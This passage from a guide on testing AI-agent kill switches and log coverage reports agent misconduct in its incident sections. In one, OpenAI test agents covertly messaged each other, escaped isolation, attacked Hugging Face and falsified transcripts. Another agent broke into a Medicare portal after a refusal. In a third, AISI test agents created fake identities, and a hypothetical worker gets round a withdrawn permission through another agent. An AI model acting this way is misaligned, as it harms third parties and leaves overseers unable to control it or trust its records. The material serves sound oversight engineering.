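3. Send test actions down every path, each with a unique label. For example, pay one cent to a test account with the reference "coverage-path-07-001".
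4. Wait for the longest search delay, then match the two records entry by entry.
5. Make one test action break a rule that should raise an alarm, and time how long it takes until a person responds.

Ordinary traffic may not use every path during the test, so the team has to trigger the rare ones. It can test the retry program by making a test copy of the payment service time out, but to test the nightly job it has to run the job or wait until midnight.

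One test action per path is enough to find a path that logs nothing, but it will usually miss a path that loses only some of its entries. If a path loses a fraction q of its entries at random, the chance that n test actions all appear in the log is (1 − q)ⁿ. A path that loses one entry in ten therefore passes a single test 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss, the team needs 29 test actions on that path, or 299 on a path that loses one entry in a hundred. Losses often come in bursts when a system is busy, so the team should run these tests under realistic load.

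The team may also find log entries with no matching refund in the ledger. The harness may have logged the request before the payment service refused it, or logged one refund twice. These entries don't reduce coverage, but they can hide refunds that are missing from the log if the team compares only the totals.

Some effects have no convenient record to check. If an agent sends a customer a rude or false message, the mail provider's records show only that a message was sent. Customer complaints can reveal some of these effects, but slowly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary monitoring has missed. For many outages, it was the main way engineers learned of the problem.

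The last step tests the people as well as the software, because an alert that fires correctly won't lead anyone to press the switch if it goes to an inbox nobody reads.

### How entries go missing

Many teams deliberately record only a sample of what their systems do. A 10% sample is enough to estimate how long a typical refund takes, but it omits 9,000 of the 10,000 refunds. The programs that a worker calls often follow the worker's sampling decision, so the records contain either every step behind a refund or none of them. The retailer can sample routine steps, such as looking up an order, and still log every refund.

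Entries can also be lost on their way to the log. Programs usually collect them in memory and send them in batches. The standard batching component of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, holds up to 2,048 entries by default and sends them at least every five seconds. If the receiving system can't keep up and the buffer fills, the component discards new entries, so the log can miss some of the actions of a runaway agent that generates entries too quickly.

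A kill switch can cause the same loss. If it ends all 40 workers' processes before they can send the entries in memory, up to about five seconds of entries could be lost. At two refunds a second, those would be the entries for ten refunds, which are needed to time the stop.

The independent record may also have gaps. CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud audit service, records changes to a customer's setup by default, but it doesn't record when individual stored files are read or deleted unless the customer turns that on. Google Cloud leaves most data-access logs off by default too. If the retailer plans to compare an agent's log with a cloud audit log, it should first delete a test file and check that the deletion appears in the audit log.

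When agents share credentials, nobody can tell from the records which one took an action. If all 40 workers use one payment key, the ledger can show that a worker made a refund but not which one. Google's rule that agents must not work with their developers' standing credentials helps here too, since otherwise the log would attribute an agent's actions to its developer.

The record of who took an action can be lost permanently. OpenAI said on its status page that it was restoring missing audit events, such as the creation and deletion of API keys, but that it could not restore the field identifying who had acted because its stored data didn't contain it.

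Delegation can also leave gaps in the records. Programs can attach a trace identifier to a request so that engineers can later join the log entries from every program that handled it, but each program has to pass the identifier on. If worker 17 puts a refund in a queue without it, the payout agent's entry looks like the start of an unrelated job. Pathak and Jain's prototype failed to prevent about 37 violations in 48 hours of operation. About nine of them had incomplete delegation records because agents had timed out or retried.

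OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording AI agents define entries for creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool, with fields for the agent's name and identifier. In 2025 the project still classed the conventions as in development, so field names could change between versions. After an upgrade, a team's searches might return nothing even though the entries exist. The conventions define the format of entries but don't ensure that the retailer's retry program writes them.

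### A prototype that watches for gaps

Pathak and Jain's prototype acted on telemetry as it arrived. Its five order-processing agents, built with LangChain's software, handled the personal data of customers in the European Union. Each operation produced a signed OpenTelemetry entry, to which the researchers added fields such as the data's sensitivity, its legal region and the chain of agents that had handled it. The system checked every entry against 25 rules and could respond with anything from an alert to a quarantine, which withdrew the agent's tool tokens and blocked its network traffic.

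The main test consisted of ten runs of 500 operations, each with 25 deliberate violations. The prototype prevented 98.3% of them, compared with 78.8% for a system that checked each agent separately. Pathak and Jain attribute the difference to the recorded chain. For example, an order agent may pass a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which passes them to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable by itself, so the violation is visible only in the full sequence.

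The prototype took a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it. In the slowest 1% of cases, these times exceeded 23.1 and 192 milliseconds. Both times are measured from the end of a logged operation, but the paper counts a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished. These definitions are hard to reconcile unless most violations took several logged steps, so that the system could stop a later step.

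The prototype also looks for missing entries. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose stages are not observed directly. An order agent, for example, starts, validates the order, routes it and confirms it, and each stage tends to produce certain log entries. Pathak and Jain trained the model on 8,000 normal sequences collected over 12 hours. It then calculates the probability of each new sequence and raises an alert if the sequence is less probable than 95% of the training sequences.

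The model caught 92.3% of the omissions. An earlier version that only counted entries caught 71%, because many agents' activity naturally varies over time. Most of the omissions the model missed involved retries and fallbacks that were not in its training data.

Such a model would probably miss the retailer's silent retry program. The program has never logged anything, so the model would have learned to treat its silence as normal. The ledger doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on past telemetry. The model could be more useful between coverage tests, for detecting when a path that used to log refunds suddenly stops doing so.

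Pathak and Jain tested known types of violation at a fixed rate, and they acknowledge that an agent trying to evade the system might do better. They also built the competing systems themselves from published specifications.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July.

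The agents could install software packages from Artifactory, an internal server. They also used it to leave messages for one another, at first in files and later in folder names. They exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when people noticed part of this.

| Date in 2026 | What came to OpenAI's attention | What followed |
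|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on doing both in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of Artifactory, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the known flaws; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
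| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual requests linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The records captured much of what the agents did. OpenAI later gave METR's investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI hadn't been checking these records closely enough as they came in. It already had software that examined models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on coding agents inside the company rather than on research runs like these.

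Missing telemetry is less likely to explain the response to the alert of 27 June. A tool detected the activity, and responders identified the test behind it and knew that the agents were using the server to communicate, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped the importance of the message board by 6 July, although one of its teams had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

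Many research jobs used the same Artifactory credential, so a request made with it did not show which agent was responsible. METR says a small fraction of the activity was missing from the datasets it received, which may have been because nobody recorded it or because nobody found it.

Some records were also misleading. Agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the test's scoring software would read them to see how they had obtained an answer. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

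OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the record. Either way, the retailer shouldn't rely on a worker's transcript as proof that the worker sent no refund. The transcript can be wrong even if the worker didn't intend to deceive anyone, and the ledger would show the refund in either case.

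An independent record connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

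OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to research runs, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work. These tests resemble the retailer's marked refunds.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after investigators knew what to look for. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, and responders had not done so in June.

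### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Medicare case, the records existed for weeks before anyone found the relevant part. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get figures that were not public. After being refused, it broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia). OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that the company found no evidence of access to patients' records.

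OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI found it during a review of past activity that began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The run's records had therefore survived since June, but no alarm had prompted anyone to look at them.

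OpenAI took about another month to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it e-mailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

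In September, the agency's security team checked the agency's own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. Nobody at the agency had noticed the break-in earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might never have come to light without the e-mail.

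Both organisations therefore had some record of the agent's activity, but neither acted on it in June. A coverage ratio would not have revealed the problem, because it measures whether an entry exists, not whether anyone reads it. The retailer's fifth step is meant to catch this. For example, the retailer could send a test refund that the payment service refuses, then obtain the same refund by another path and see whether anyone is alerted. A refusal followed by a success is unusual enough to justify an alarm.

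OpenAI says it now monitors its models while tests run, and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that Kwon credited this monitoring with a faster warning in another case, when OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about an improper access within 48 hours.

### What full logging costs

Recording every refund takes little storage. The 40 workers issue 172,800 refunds a day, which at one kilobyte per entry is about 173 megabytes. If the retailer also keeps everything the model read and wrote, at perhaps 50 kilobytes a refund, it needs about 8.6 gigabytes a day. The retailer could still afford to store that much, but people are unlikely to read it all.

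Checking entries automatically costs more than storing them. Pathak and Jain estimate that running their prototype in a commercial cloud costs roughly $180 a month for five agents and $720 for 50. They measured the larger system using artificial log traffic and no working language models, and caution that their estimates may be too low.

Reading old records can be far more expensive. Shortly before the Australian hearing, according to Information Age, OpenAI said that its review of possible misconduct covered about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. OpenAI's own models were reading it on about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors, at more than $500,000 a day. METR's investigators had far less data, but still too much to read unaided, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

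Complete logs also expose customers. A refund transcript may include a name, an address and the reason for returning a medical product. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and the details of tool calls unless a team chooses to record them. Pathak and Jain mention an earlier system by Kulkarni that removes personal data before telemetry reaches storage. But if it also removes the order number, nobody can match the log entry to the ledger.

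Recording an agent's tool calls also creates a security risk, because they can contain passwords and keys. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the system could read. Earlier agents had left them there. The new agents used them to regain administrator control without repeating the original break-in. Although this storage wasn't a log, an agent could use keys found in a log the same way.

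For these reasons the retailer could keep two sets of records. The first would contain a short entry for every refund, with the time, amount, order number, agent and run, and the retailer would keep it for as long as its accounts or the law require. The second would contain the transcripts, with keys removed before storage. The retailer would keep these for a shorter period, and fewer people could read them. The workers could only add new entries to either set. An investigator who wanted to know why worker 17 paid a customer could read the transcript, but the coverage test would need only the short entries.

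New logging software can break a live system. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT, programming interface and Sora video service were degraded or unavailable between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. The company blamed the rollout of a new telemetry service, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. If the retailer adds logging to its retry program, it should test the logging on a few refunds first and have a way to turn it off.

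## Running the test and reading the result

A drill is a planned use of the kill switch under realistic load, with the result measured. The retailer has what it needs for one: a 35-second limit for the stop, a list of the paths its workers can use, and a ledger for each sink.

1. Write down the pass limit and anything else that counts as a failure.
2. Run the agents at the rate of a busy hour, with work in every phase, from a decision in progress to a message waiting in a queue.
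3. Have the person on call send the stop command, with the tools and login they would use at night.
4. Record the time of the command and of the last effect at each sink, all on one clock.
5. Keep new requests coming and watch for late effects.
6. Restart the agents and look for refunds that customers received twice or not at all.

The limit has to be set before the drill because people are good at explaining away a result. If the stop takes 41 seconds, someone will suggest that 45 is a reasonable limit. The retailer might fail a drill if any effect from the workers commits more than 35 seconds after the command, or if the restart causes a duplicate payment.

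### Loading the system and pressing the switch

Because idle agents are easy to stop, the retailer sends its 40 workers enough test requests during the drill to keep them issuing two refunds a second to test accounts. Some phases pass too quickly for a stop to catch them by chance, so the team holds work in them. It keeps refunds in flight by using a test copy of the payment service that takes ten seconds to respond. A clerk can leave approval requests unanswered, and an error from the payment service sends some refunds to the retry program. The team also starts a script, queues a batch and gives the outside agent a task. Each test refund carries a path label, as in the coverage test, so the team can trace a late one.

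All this work should be under way in the same drill. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns about teams that build recovery measures for each component but never test them together. Those teams discover a failure that spans several components only during a real incident.

Someone on call should press the switch in the test, rather than the engineer who built it, because the person on call has to find the instructions, log in and choose the right command, and may get stuck at any of these steps. AWS describes emergency instructions that refer to retired systems or to people who have moved on, and others stored on the infrastructure that has failed. The team should record the time spent looking for instructions as part of the decision, since it uses up some of the 125 seconds in which the retailer could lose $10,000.

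A failed test can look like a pass if the clocks used to time it disagree. If the operator's laptop runs four seconds fast, a stop that took 37 seconds appears to have taken 33. The retailer can avoid this by having the stop script send a one-cent refund just before the stop command, so that the payment service timestamps both ends of the interval with its own clock. The only remaining error is the time the refund takes to commit, which the team can measure beforehand. Other sinks need their own markers, such as a test e-mail.

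Suppose the last refund commits after 31 seconds, the last note in the customer database commits after 33, and the last e-mail goes out after 52. The time-to-effect is 52 seconds and the drill fails, even though no money moved after the limit.

If the voucher supplier's records for those minutes are missing, the result is indeterminate, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol. According to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military systems, this result is the easiest to mishandle, since an organisation may carry on simply because it can't prove that anything dangerous is happening.

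### Restarting the workers

If a refund takes two seconds to complete and the workers issue two a second, about four refunds are in progress when the stop arrives. A restarted worker might send any of them again. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* advises businesses to check whether a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. The team can check this for each of the four orders before it restarts the workers. After the restart, it searches the ledger for orders refunded twice and customers still waiting for a refund.

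Four orders are too few to reliably reveal a rare fault. If a restart duplicates one in-flight refund in a hundred, a single drill has about a 4% chance of showing the fault, and 59 drills have about a 91% chance of showing it at least once.

### A stop test for one harness

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sets out a smaller test, which covers the phases of a single turn. Its author, Resham Joshi, replaces the model provider with a scripted one, a program that returns prepared replies and can hold a request open for as long as the test needs. The test can then send a stop at a chosen moment:

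- before the request goes out
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook (a program that the user has set to run at a fixed point, such as before a tool)
- while a tool is running
- during the wait before a retry

Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook stops thirty times each because a single test could easily miss a race, a fault that depends on which of two events the software handles first. If a clerk clicks "Allow" at the moment the operator presses "Stop", the harness may process the click first in one run and the stop first in the next.

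There is no stated reason for choosing thirty repeats. Thirty repeats have a 96% chance of revealing a race condition that makes one stop in ten fail, but only a 26% chance if it makes one in a hundred fail.

After each stop, the test checks that no new tool call or model request has started and that no process launched by the harness is still alive. It also checks what the harness reports to the model about each interrupted call, whether the program exits with the right code, and whether the session-end hooks ran. It counts requests by sequence number because a timestamp can't show the order of two events in the same millisecond.

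One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. Such a result is worth taking seriously because the true failure rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 44%, at 95% confidence.

Joshi found other faults when running the harness in one-shot mode, in which it takes a single instruction and exits. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted. In one run, a command with a three-second limit kept running until it finished, even though the harness had reported it as timed out, and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

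The Ctrl-C fault, in which a command finished after the harness had reported it as aborted, also appeared in this mode. Joshi's scripted tests had covered stops during a tool run, but the fault appeared only when Joshi sent the keystroke through a terminal, as a user would. The harness then exited with code 0, which by convention means success, so a monitoring program that read only the exit code would have missed the fault.

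Joshi got better results with a harsher stop. Killing the whole harness during a command also ended the command in all three trials. When the harness resumed, it sent the model a warning that the outcome was unknown and that the model should check before repeating the command. The refund workers need the same warning about the four refunds in progress.

Joshi built the harness, designed the checklist and scored the results without a second rater, and has not published the test programs. The faults also come from one mode of one harness, but any team can test its own harness at the same six moments.

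### How long to keep watching

When the ledger goes quiet, the operator can't tell at first whether every worker has stopped or one is between refunds. Suppose a surviving worker acts r times a second on average, at random moments. The chance that it does nothing for t seconds is

P(silence) = e^(−rt)

The chance of not seeing a survivor act falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so the team has to watch for about 3/r to have a 95% chance of seeing it act.

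Each refund worker acts every 20 seconds on average, so the team needs to watch for 60 seconds to have a 95% chance of catching a single worker that is still running, or 92 seconds for a 99% chance. Using the whole fleet's rate of two refunds a second would give a watching time of only 1.5 seconds. That is long enough to notice if all 40 workers are still running, but if only one is, it would issue no refunds in that time 93% of the time.

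The team also has to keep the test requests running until the watch is over. If it turns them off when it sends the stop, a worker that missed the command will have no refunds to make, and the absence of refunds won't show that it stopped.

The less often a job issues refunds, the longer it takes to rule out that it is still running. A job that issues a refund about once an hour needs three hours of watching, and one that issues a refund once a night needs three nights. To avoid the wait, the team can trigger the stop and then run the hourly job by hand, move the test system's clock past midnight, or send a "parcel returned" notice to the webhook. If the stop covers these paths, none of these attempts produces a refund.

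Some late work runs after a fixed delay rather than at random. Worker 9's batch, queued to run 12 minutes after the command, will show no activity for 12 minutes and then pay 100 customers, so a 60-second watch would always miss it. The team should therefore calculate 3/r for the slowest path it hasn't triggered, find the longest delay built into any queue, retry or schedule, and keep watching for the longer of the two times.

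### How many stops to run

A switch that meets the limit once may miss it the next time, for example because the workers happened to poll at a bad moment. The arithmetic is the same as for lost log entries. If a share p of all stops meets the limit, the probability that n stops all meet it is pⁿ. For p = 0.95, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, so after 59 drills without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops meet the limit. To say the same of 99% of stops, the team needs 299 drills without a failure.

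| Drills without a failure | Share of stops that meet the limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least 36% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 30 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

Three successful drills are reassuring to watch, but they are compatible with a switch that is late more often than not.

A team that wants to allow for one failure can plan 93 drills instead of 59 and accept at most one late stop. It has to choose that plan before it starts, because if it keeps running drills until it gets 59 passes in a row, even a poor switch will eventually pass. After a repair, the count starts again at zero, since the earlier drills tested a different switch.

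The result should be the number of late stops, because an average can hide them. If 58 stops take six seconds each and one takes 12 minutes, the average is 18 seconds, well within the retailer's limit of 35. An article in Eurasia Review makes the same point about military systems, where an average response time should never hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent, and that they resemble each other and the emergencies they represent. If a script restarts all the workers before every drill and sends the stop exactly a minute later, the workers are at the same point in their polling cycle each time, so 59 drills test only one case. Sending the stop at a random moment fixes this. It's harder to vary the condition of the network or the payment service, and 59 drills on one quiet night don't show how the switch behaves on the busiest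 day of the year. The same opinion article recommends reporting the configuration, workload, failure conditions and limits behind each result, so that readers can judge how far the result applies.

Spreading the drills over different phases gives weaker evidence about each phase. If the team divides 59 stops among the six moments in Joshi's test, each gets about ten, which supports a claim of only 74%. A fault that occurs only while an approval is open could go unnoticed. That risk is a good reason to repeat the phases where races are likely, as Joshi does.

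At five minutes each, 59 drills take about five hours and 299 take about 25 hours. Nobody on call will send 299 stops by hand, so software has to send most of them. The team should report manual stops separately, because they also test the login, the instructions and the person sending them.

### Staging or production

Most of these drills have to take place in staging, a copy of the live system that customers don't use. The team can break the payment service there on purpose and repeat a failed stop until they understand the failure, without risking anyone's money. A tabletop exercise, where people only talk through the emergency instructions, takes less effort and is typical of the third of AWS's five maturity levels. It can't measure how long a stop takes, though it may reveal that a phone number is out of date.

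Staging may lack the conditions that make a stop slow in production. It may have four workers instead of 40, an empty queue and a simulated payment service that responds without delay. Zhan and colleagues' confirmation times rose nearly sixfold once queues formed.

Tests in staging can also cause harm. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber security test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. After staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Before a drill, the retailer should make sure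 its test workers hold no live payment keys and can't reach real customers.

A drill in production uses the real queues, permissions and on-call staff, but it also affects real customers. Stopping all 40 workers for five minutes in a busy hour delays about 600 refunds, and a faulty restart could pay some of those customers twice.

It also shows whether the business can manage without its agents. AWS wants staff to rehearse instructions they can follow without the agent infrastructure. If ten clerks each need two minutes per refund, they can handle 25 of the 600. The retailer may accept this for a short stop, but it should know the figure before an emergency, because an operator who expects chaos will hesitate to press the switch.

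The retailer could start by stopping one production worker at a quiet hour, then five, and stop the whole fleet only after both drills have gone well. A few such drills can't support a claim about 95% of stops, but they can test whether stop times in staging are representative of production. If stop times in the two environments follow the same distribution, a production stop has only a 1 in 60 chance of being slower than all 59 staging stops. If the first production stop is slower than all of them, the team should suspect that stops are faster in staging than in production.

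### Cloudflare's kill switch

Using a kill switch in production can itself trigger a failure. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, used a kill switch on a type of rule it had never switched off before, and websites across its network began returning errors. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the switch triggered a bug in older code that processed the switch's result. The outage did not involve AI agents.

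Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer in the company's web firewall from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off. That second change went out through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

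The firewall compares each web request with a set of rules. Each rule selects some of the traffic and applies an action, such as blocking it. The "execute" action runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used a rule with this action to run its test rules. When the engineers applied the kill switch, the firewall correctly skipped that rule. But the code that collected the results still tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist. The code failed, and visitors received an error instead of the website.

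The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. They all used an older version of its software together with a particular set of rules. The error didn't occur in the newer version, which is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake.

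Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully in several earlier incidents, and its engineers followed the written procedure this time. But none of the earlier uses involved an "execute" rule, so they were not evidence that the switch would work on one. The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund tool. Suppose it has switched the tool off dozens of times, but never while an order also included a gift voucher. The first time that happens, the code that adds up the refund and the voucher might find no refund result and crash, taking down the order page for everyone. A drill therefore has to cover each kind of thing the switch can turn off, as well as each way of sending the command.

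Teams should also drill the reversal, because timing only the stop doesn't show how long it takes to undo one that causes problems. Cloudflare's switch took about a minute to reach every server, but 24 minutes passed before engineers reversed it, even though they had identified the problem shortly after the change. The post-mortem doesn't explain the delay.

Cloudflare's remedy is to release configuration changes in stages, with health checks and quick rollback, as it already does with software. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) described the wider plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", which also responds to a longer outage on 18 November and takes priority over all the company's other work.

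Sending a stop in stages limits the damage from a faulty kill switch but delays a working one. If the retailer sends a stop to one worker, waits ten seconds to see that nothing breaks and then sends it to the other 39, it has used ten of its 35 seconds. It might accept that delay for a switch it has never tried on a live system. If the switch has passed many drills on the same kind of work, stopping all 40 workers at once is probably less risky.

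The outage isn't strong evidence against having kill switches. The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still favours them, arguing that systems will always end up behaving in unexpected ways and that operators can respond better if they can change that behaviour while the system runs.

### Agents that work as a team

Drills that test agents one at a time can miss work that several agents keep going together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for agents working as a team. The organisation tells the agents to stand down, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The article says an organisation should give agents no access until it is sure they will stop. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents cooperated.

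A worker may stop acting while its payment key still works, or lose its key while its script continues to change files. The retailer should therefore check both access and activity, without relying on an agent's reply that it has stopped. To check access, it can try each stopped worker's key on a one-cent refund, which the payment service should refuse. To check activity, it can watch the sinks and list the programs still running on the workers' machines.

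*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes a small version of a team drill. The tester starts two helper agents, stops the agent that created them, and checks that none of their processes are still running and that each helper's record shows who stopped it. One fault to look for is a command that a helper started early and that keeps running after the stop.

Larger teams of agents can fail in ways that a single agent would not. Suppose the retailer's scheduler detects that worker 17 has stopped responding and reassigns its unfinished refund to worker 18. The retailer wants this to happen after a crash, but if a kill switch stopped worker 17, the reassignment continues the work that the switch was meant to stop. A drill with worker 17 alone would pass because no other worker is there to take over the refund.

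The retailer can test combinations of roles rather than of individual workers, because 40 workers have more than a trillion combinations. If the system has refund workers, a payout agent, a voucher agent and a scheduler, there are 15 ways to stop one or more of the four roles. Testing each way 59 times takes 885 drills, or about 74 hours at five minutes per drill. A team with less time could start with the combinations it would use in an emergency.

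Narrow stops need particular care because the other agents stay active. A Eurasia Review article recommends tests in which an agent can finish its task only by exceeding its permission, and would fail any system that finishes through an unauthorised workaround. In the retailer's drill, the operator could withdraw refund permission from workers 1 to 20 and leave them running. Worker 17 might then ask worker 31, which still has permission, to refund worker 17's customer. The ledger would show an ordinary refund by worker 31. Only a label that stays with the task would show that the refund came from work the operator had stopped.

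## What laws and official guidance ask for

Nobody requires the retailer to run its drill. Firms that trade shares by computer have had such duties for years, while the rules for AI agents are newer and mostly weaker. The rules can be compared by whether they require a kill switch, tests of the switch, a time limit for it to act, and a log of activity.

### Automated trading

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, traded for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure in an October 2013 order.

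Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Power Peg began sending orders without tracking which ones exchanges had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

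Knight's systems had recorded the problem 89 minutes earlier. From 8:01 a.m. they sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The firm also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and new orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. A prepared command to cut the router off from the exchanges would have worked without a diagnosis. The delay cost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. The SEC added a $12 million penalty.

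In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch since January 2018. The switch must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to any trading venue, though it can't undo completed trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

Each year the firm has to assess its trading systems and controls. Its risk staff write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. If the retailer followed the same rule and its peak over the previous six months was two refunds a second, it would run its drill at four refunds a second. The firm must also test its business continuity arrangements every year, including those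 for shutting down an algorithm.

The regulation doesn't specify how many seconds the cancellation may take, but it requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders for five years, and a companion regulation requires their clocks to stay within 100 microseconds of standard time. Clocks that accurate would prevent the four-second error that could turn the retailer's failed drill into a pass.

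These rules are easier to follow in share trading than for the retailer, because exchanges can cancel a pending order and keep their own record of it, while the retailer's voucher supplier may do neither.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's requirements for stopping and logging apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but its recruitment agent could be.

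Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A payment system that halts after reserving a customer's money, with no way to release it, might not meet this requirement.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, using measures and thresholds set in advance, and to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, which covers the stop button, so the test should include the stop procedure, although the Act doesn't order a separate test of it. The Act sets no time limit for stopping, so one provider could choose a threshold of 30 seconds and another 30 minutes.

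Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is longer than the 54 days that passed before OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. But the AI system produces these logs itself, and Article 12 doesn't require anyone to compare them with an independent record.

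Deployers must also assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Because these duties are separate from the provider's, a provider could supply a working stop button that no one at the deployer has been trained to use.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

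### Advice to organisations that run agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. It is not legally binding, but it applies to the retailer's situation more directly than the AI Act does.

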